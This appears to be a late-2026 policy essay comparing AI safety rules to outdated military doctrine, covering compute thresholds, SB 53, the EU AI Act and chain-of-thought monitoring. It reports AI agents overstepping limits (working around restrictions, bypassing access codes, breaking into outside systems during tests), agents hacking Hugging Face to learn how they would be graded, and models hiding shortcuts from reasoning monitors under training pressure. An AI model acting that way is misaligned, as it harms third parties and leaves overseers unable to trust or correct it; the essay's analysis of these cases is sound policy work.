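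This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or an access code to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Stan adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

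A month earlier, Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' real systems during tests of its hacking ability. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and missed the fourth because the search had left out some of the records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

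These cases are a problem for rules that begin at release, some more than others. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so a law that applied from release would already have covered it. The fourth break-in, in January 2026, is a clearer example because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. In all the hacking cases, the harm came from the testing itself. The first rules treated tests as a safeguard against harm, which made sense for a chatbot because its answers go only to the person testing it. But an agent under test can reach other people's computers if somebody has connected the test to them.

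Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for its internal tests and changing its training. White House officials told AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and to fix them.

A company's own use of its models also matters more as the models take on its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that is roughly right, a model can have large effects before any customer sees it, by helping to build the next one. The doubt over whether the EU Act covers a model that its maker uses only for research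 would then matter in practice.

Outsiders have begun to see more of this work. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. At both companies the outside evaluators publish their own conclusions, but the company can remove confidential information.

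That last condition can matter a lot. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of research, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and indicate which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. This is better than a company testing itself in private, but both arrangements are voluntary, and readers still have to trust METR on the most important part.

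### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models seemed to offer safety researchers a new way to catch cheating. A model that writes out its steps before answering might also write down that it intends to cheat, and a person or another model could then read this and intervene. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several leading laboratories and research groups, made this case but called the opportunity fragile, because later training could easily spoil it. That warning made this assumption more cautious than the earlier ones.

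The danger is that training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a second model to read an agent's reasoning and detect cheating. This worked until they began penalising the agent in training whenever the second model caught it. Under heavy training, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

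Google did something similar by accident, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the training had worked well. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

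This was one training run, and Google noticed the problem, so it hardly proves that written reasoning is useless. Developers can check the reasoning against what the model did, and a model is still easier to supervise when its reasoning reveals most of its shortcuts than when it reveals none. The case mainly shows that the method depends on how companies train their models, which outsiders rarely know much about. The EU's code includes transparency into a model's reasoning among possible safeguards, but none of the main laws requires a developer to keep that reasoning readable or to disclose that training has damaged it.

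### Where the rules stood in December 2026

Lawmakers and companies corrected some of these assumptions and kept others:

| Rule | Which models or companies it covers | Older assumptions it still carries | How long the revision took |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Training size; release, in part | Code: 19 months after the political agreement; threshold: unchanged after three years |
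| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Training size | 12 months after the veto of an earlier bill |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Training size | About 18 months from passage to taking effect |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models that do well on a secret test of hacking ability | Release; mainly misuse | 31 months after Biden's order |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Its own models | Tests will reveal danger in time | 29 months after the first version |

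All five also rely mostly on tests of single models, although the EU's code and Anthropic's policy leave room for others.

The EU changed its guidance but kept its threshold. Companies that follow the code assess risks both during development and after release, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. This considerably softens the assumption that risk begins at release, but the Act's duties still apply to models that a company puts on the market. Leicht considers the code a repair made necessary when developers turned to inference compute and to releasing models in frequent small steps, which made the Act's threshold and its duties before release "onerous and confusing". The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after their duties began.

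California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have been poor at identifying the most advanced models by mid-2025. SB 53 also has a threshold, but it counts the computation used in reinforcement learning and other later training. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they depend partly on the company and not only on the model. These developers must publish a safety framework, report the most serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Leicht had described such transparency measures as sensible first steps, because they remain useful whatever makes a model capable.

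SB 53 goes furthest in covering unreleased models. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so the law probably would not have required Anthropic to report the false murder tip or even the break-ins.

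New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The law makes the same assumption about training size as California's. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double about five times in the year and a half between the vote and the start date.

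The federal government had no general rule for advanced models for more than 16 months after President Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework built around cybersecurity. The order drops training compute as a criterion and covers models based on their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials had 60 days to prepare a classified set of tests. The developer of a covered model can give the government up to 30 days of access before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("The US issues a new AI executive order"), an article by 王 (2026) in a Chinese military newspaper. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*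 reports that an official later told reporters the framework was complete.

Testing for a dangerous ability is more direct than counting operations, and it would catch a small model that was very good at hacking. But Leicht argues that a developer can train a model to do well on a known test, or make it do badly on purpose to escape the rules. Keeping the tests secret helps with the first problem but does little about the second. The order also covers only one kind of danger, and it leaves the old assumption about release intact, since the government sees a model only when the company is nearly ready to sell it. Tech Times points out that officials cannot block a launch, whatever they find.

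Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to classify because it corrected one assumption and withdrew a promise. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months, so it no longer has to wait for a new model before reporting on what its existing ones can do. But it also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the same argument applied in September 2023, when the company made the promise. Although the technology had changed a good deal in the 29 months since, Anthropic had mainly changed its mind about its competitors.

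## Does the military comparison hold for AI safety?

The rules for advanced AI have dated quickly, but rules for new technologies usually do. To compare them with the French doctrine of 1940, a critic has to show that AI safety meets the same four conditions as a defeated army. As premises, they look like this:

1. Borrowed model: the AI safety regime takes its picture of danger from the language models its designers knew.
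2. Costly commitment: the regime is slow or expensive to change.
3. Relevant difference: later AI systems will differ from those models in ways that matter for safety.
4. Failure caused by that difference: the safeguards will fail because of it, and not because of something else.

The third premise has a modest version and a radical one, which are easily confused. In the modest version, later systems differ from the first ChatGPT as reasoning models and agents do, which has already happened. In the radical version, the most dangerous AI will not be a language model at all, but few people in the field expect this. The modest version is true but leaves the fourth premise in doubt, while the radical version is itself doubtful but would make the fourth premise fairly convincing.

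### Where the picture of danger comes from

The rules themselves provide good evidence for the first premise, and both Caputo and Leicht criticise them for relying on the technology of the day.

But the drafters did look ahead. When Anderljung and Korinek argued for regulation in Lawfare, they were mainly worried about the next generation of models, which might spread persuasive disinformation on a large scale or evade human control. They expected these models to need much more computation than any before them. They forecast the dangers, but they took their warning sign, the amount of computation, from past experience. Similarly, the RAF in the 1930s imagined a new kind of war but estimated its casualties from a few raids in 1917 and 1918.

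The premise therefore holds for the way the rules pick out dangerous models, and only partly for the dangers they cover.

### How hard the regime is to change

Most AI rules are much easier to change than a fort. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without new legislation, and President Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature. Some commitments have proved too easy to change, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, which lasted 29 months.

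People's skills are harder to change than rules. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Byrnes disagrees with that majority and may overstate its size. But if he is even roughly right, most of the field's experience is with one kind of system. That experience is more like an army's training than its fortifications.

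Leicht thinks rules will stick because the first big AI shock will push politicians to take sides and write laws, and later shocks will have less effect because those laws already exist. The first shock may also concern a minor danger, since companies work hardest to prevent the worst ones. Suppose a faked video of a finance minister causes a stock market panic. Parliament passes a strict law on faked videos, and when someone warns of a worse danger two years later, ministers reply that they have already dealt with AI.

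His example is the Maginot Line. In his version, German rhetoric and "land grabbing" in the early 1930s woke up a complacent French defence establishment, which stepped up work on the Line and finished it in 1938. The dates do not support this very well:

| Date | French fortification | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Army council agrees on large forts | Army limited to 100,000 men |
| January 1930 | Law funding the Line | French troops still in the Rhineland |
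| January 1933 | Building under way | Hitler becomes chancellor |
| July 1934 | Second law extends the Line | |
| March 1936 | | Troops enter the Rhineland |
| March 1938 | | Annexation of Austria |

France had chosen the forts and approved the money before Hitler took power, and Germany seized no territory in the early 1930s. The French were thinking mainly of the invasion of 1914 and the approaching withdrawal of their troops from the Rhineland. The 1934 law fits Leicht's account better, but it only added to an existing system. He also treats the German advance through the Ardennes as proof that the Line was useless, although its builders had meant it to divert an attack elsewhere.

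Israel's barrier around Gaza would have been a better example. Israel built an underground wall after the shock of the tunnels in 2014, but the attackers of October 2023 crossed above ground.

The incidents of 2026 are an early test of Leicht's argument, and he seems to have been wrong that near misses would attract little attention. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test would grade them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls the public reaction to such cases "fierce", although the harm was fairly small.

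It is too early to say whether Leicht was right that the first shock will leave policy fixed on the wrong danger. The American order of June 2026 dealt only with hacking even before the break-ins made hacking more prominent. Kapoor and Narayanan think hacking deserves this attention because agents can carry out cyberattacks without human help. If the worst harm eventually comes from something like an engineered disease, the focus on hacking will look much more like Leicht's Maginot Line.

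### A different kind of AI

Byrnes makes the best-known case for the radical version of the third premise. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, while people learn mainly in other ways. The human brain grows from a fairly small set of genes and has hardly changed since the Stone Age, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models make up for lacking it with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

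He expects the discovery to change things very quickly. Training a system as capable as a person might take a single gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. Once such a system did anything impressive, developers might need at most two years and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. They might get there before releasing the system or even using it much themselves. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that, without a conceptual breakthrough in safety, the superintelligence would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people lived or died.

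Almost none of the present rules would work against this. If the 2022 figure was about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of it is 10^21, which is one ten-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold. Tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system, so watching a few companies and their data centres would help little. Tests would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test and learn to do the task a week later.

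Byrnes admits that he could be wrong, and he does not want to discourage others from planning for more powerful language models. His argument from the brain shows that a better way of learning exists, but that method may be hard to put on a computer, and language models may reach the same abilities by another route. He also thinks imitation limits them to existing human knowledge, but reasoning models also learn from their own attempts at problems, which could take them beyond what people already know. His standard for human-level AI is demanding, since the AI must found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help.

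In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that current models are the best guide to the future even if a breakthrough is necessary. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the latest big advance is T years old, the chance of another equally big one within t years is:

t / (T + t)

This gives a 25 per cent chance when t is a third of T, and 50 per cent when the two are equal. Alexander applies the rule to the first two rows below, and the third extends it to the change that o1 brought:

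| Advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | About 5 years | 16 years |
| The transformer, the design behind language models (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Long reasoning before an answer (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

The rule uses no information about AI, and the results depend heavily on what counts as an equal advance. But the last row matters most for regulators, because a change of that size was enough to undermine the compute threshold. Whether or not they agree with Byrnes, regulators should probably expect another change that large before they finish their next law.

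Alexander also thinks that big companies will not risk much on new designs while extra computation keeps improving the old one. If progress stops, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have and continue from where language models left off. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that developers could combine a new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. If they are right, the same few companies would build the next kind of AI, and rules for those companies would still cover it. The main dispute for regulators is therefore whether a newcomer with a few chips could overtake those companies.

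None of this proves that today's safety work would carry over, but some of it should, because it does not depend on how an AI system works. A company can secure any model, limit which computers it can reach, report accidents and protect employees who speak out. Other methods depend on features of language models. Monitoring written reasoning, for example, requires a system that reasons in words. Britain's air defences in 1940 also combined old and new methods. Fighter Command kept the map tables of 1918 and replaced the part of the system that faster bombers had made useless. It had time to do so, but Byrnes's two years might not be enough to adapt AI safety work.

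### What has made the safeguards fail so far

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, to show that a compute threshold can already miss a capable model. O1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. A Microsoft paper estimated that it has about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. At that size, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly a tenth of the compute threshold in SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in the month o1-mini was released. Dozens of such models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, but each would still fall below the threshold.

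A model that the rules miss does not necessarily cause harm, however, and nobody has shown that o1-mini did serious damage. The serious incidents of 2026 involved models from large companies that the rules already covered. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that critics of the industry blame many of these incidents on the companies' own security lapses. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act required OpenAI to report that attack, although it may not require companies to report future incidents.

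On this evidence, the fourth premise looks weak. A company that leaves an agent connected to the internet by mistake has made an ordinary error, as Gamelin did when he sent his reserve to the wrong place. But experience with the previous generation of AI may have contributed to the error. Testing a chatbot was harmless, so companies had little reason to treat a test as dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they also paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

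Many safety researchers read the same incidents differently. They expect agents to get better at hiding their reasoning, and expect precautions that would have worked in 2026 to stop working as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that control methods can keep pace with better agents, but only if companies invest in those methods. If precautions start to fail at companies that apply them properly, the fourth premise will be much stronger.

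### Planning for an imagined superintelligence

Preparing for the wrong future war can do as much harm as preparing for the last one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect people and institutions to adopt AI gradually and keep control of it, as they did with earlier technologies. They oppose drastic policies that make sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, especially attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few approved companies.

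Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting access to powerful models could make other dangers worse. If most businesses depended on the same two or three models, a flaw in one would expose all the businesses using it, and only employees of the companies that made the models could study them closely. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly blames the fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making powerful models widely available would help if their view is right but could be disastrous if it is wrong. They don't think a compromise between restricting and widening access would work.

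Britain's bombing forecasts of the 1930s were badly wrong too, but the shelters and evacuation plans they led to were still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on what they call "no regret" policies, which likewise help even if the forecast is wrong. These include early warning systems, incident reports and more technical experts in government.

They have changed their view of AI since 2025, and now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI beginning to improve itself. That is a large exception, since their opponents fear exactly such a discontinuity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*,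 plan to look for signs of it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that AI can speed up research well before it can write a good paper alone.

Byrnes and these critics expect very different futures, but both think monitoring data centres will do little good. Byrnes expects the dangerous system to need hardly any computation, while Narayanan and Kapoor point out that training keeps getting cheaper. When people with such different forecasts doubt the same measure, regulators should be wary of relying on it.

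### How AI differs from an enemy army

An enemy studies the defence and looks for a way round it. The Egyptians planned their crossing of the Suez Canal around what had worked for Israel in 1967. Accidental AI failures involve no such search, so a gap in the rules may go unnoticed for years without doing harm. The military comparison therefore overstates the danger from accidents. It fits criminals much better, since they do search for weaknesses. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Google's accidental penalty reduced the shortcuts its model discussed openly and increased the hidden ones.

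The two cases also differ in how often plans are tested. The French army went more than twenty years without a major war to test its doctrine, while AI developers release new models every few months and learn something from each. In Howard's terms, they get many more sightings through the fog. But laws change more slowly than models. California took a year to replace the bill its governor had vetoed, and in a year, at METR's latest rate, the tasks that AI can complete become about ten times longer.

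Frequent tests also help only if small failures come before large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think this happened in 2026, when the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Byrnes expects no such warning from a new kind of AI, because it would seem unimpressive until shortly before it became overwhelming. So far the evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan, but all of it comes from language models.

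The regulated companies also choose the next design, so they can find ways to avoid the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company could keep its models just below a threshold. If the rules applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, a company would also have a reason not to look for those abilities. But a government can order a company to reveal what it is building. The Allies learned of the German plan in January 1940 only because an aircraft came down in Belgium, and the Germans then changed the plan. A regulator that keeps asking about designs in advance has an advantage that no general staff could expect.

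### Review clauses and capability triggers

The French army called its instructions of 1921 provisional but kept them for fifteen years. Review clauses usually have this weakness, because they let officials update a rule but seldom require them to. The EU has likewise not used its power to change its compute threshold so far.

Reviews cost expert time and leave companies unsure what the rules will be. They can also fail when officials do carry them out, because a better number may not fix a bad measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions that a definition of training compute would have to settle:

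- Does the computation used to produce artificial training data count?
- Does a failed experiment count?
- What about a model that goes on learning while people use it?
- If a large model designs a small one, should the small one fall under the same rules?

A stricter clause would make the threshold expire on a fixed date unless officials renewed it. They would then have to decide whether to keep it, but a divided government might let it lapse and go a long time without replacing it, as the United States did after Trump revoked Biden's order.

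Capability triggers seem more direct, since they impose a duty when a model can do something dangerous, however its developer trained it. But they require good tests, which are expensive and soon out of date. Leicht thinks that a trigger will be either too vague for companies to follow or so specific that companies can manipulate it. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing until later. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a dangerous ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure.

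Before the 1973 war, Israel's intelligence chiefs in effect relied on a capability trigger, since they expected no attack until Egypt got better aircraft or missiles. Egypt attacked without them because it had found a plan that did not need them. A regulator who waits for AI to pass a test of expert hacking could likewise miss a thousand mediocre agents doing damage together.

### Rules aimed at companies

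Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. In their example, the rules apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. American law treats many banks and insurers similarly, because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear power stations.

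This would deal with several problems that model thresholds leave open. A developer would have to report major new abilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model or whether the company had released it. The rules could also cover trading software that a company runs only for itself, or the theft of a secret training method. Legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often, because the biggest spenders change less often than their models do. California's SB 53 already partly takes this approach by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test.

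The rules impose costs on a few rich companies, which can afford them, and require officials to understand those companies. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with that, as they do in banking and labour law, since there are few companies to watch. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper systems, the rules will miss whoever builds them, and they admit that they have no very good answer. Byrnes's scenario is an extreme case of this problem.

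Murray's view that armed forces prepare better with a particular enemy in mind supports rules of this kind, as long as they have the right enemy in mind, which they probably will for the next few years. The companies with the most capable models in 2026 are mostly those that led in 2023, although their models have changed a great deal.

### Exercises and reserves

An exercise can test a scenario that the planners think unlikely. General Prételat ran one in 1938 that was accurate almost to the hour, but his superiors did not act on it. The German staff's 1912 test of a full attack on Russia failed because the staff chose assumptions that produced the answer they wanted.

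For AI, an exercise might start with a small university group that trains a very capable system on a few dozen chips and tells nobody. One team plays the group, and the other plays the regulators, with only the powers they have now. The organisers record how many days pass before the regulators notice, and what they can legally do next. This would cost little compared with training a model. The main drawback is that the result could embarrass officials, so the rules should require them to publish it and respond by a fixed date. Sceptics ought to design some of the scenarios. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly recommends joint research by people with opposing views of AI.

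A reserve is harder to defend politically because it looks idle. Gamelin had one in 1939 and committed it to a plan that seemed more useful. An AI regulator's reserve could be emergency money, experts with no fixed assignment, or a legal power to act on dangers that the law does not list. The EU has a limited version of that power, since the Commission can put a model in the strictest group even if it falls below the compute threshold. Officials may use broad powers too freely. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and an emergency power invites such restrictions. Money and experts carry less of this risk, but ministers will be tempted to use them on the latest scandal. A reserve can also be well placed and still act too late, as the French tanks near Sedan did.

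Research could have a small reserve too. If Byrnes is right that 95 of every 100 people in the field study language models, moving five of them to other kinds of AI would double the number working there and shrink the main effort by about a twentieth. The researchers who moved might spend years on systems that nobody ever builds. They would also have little to experiment on, although Byrnes thinks they could start by studying the brain.
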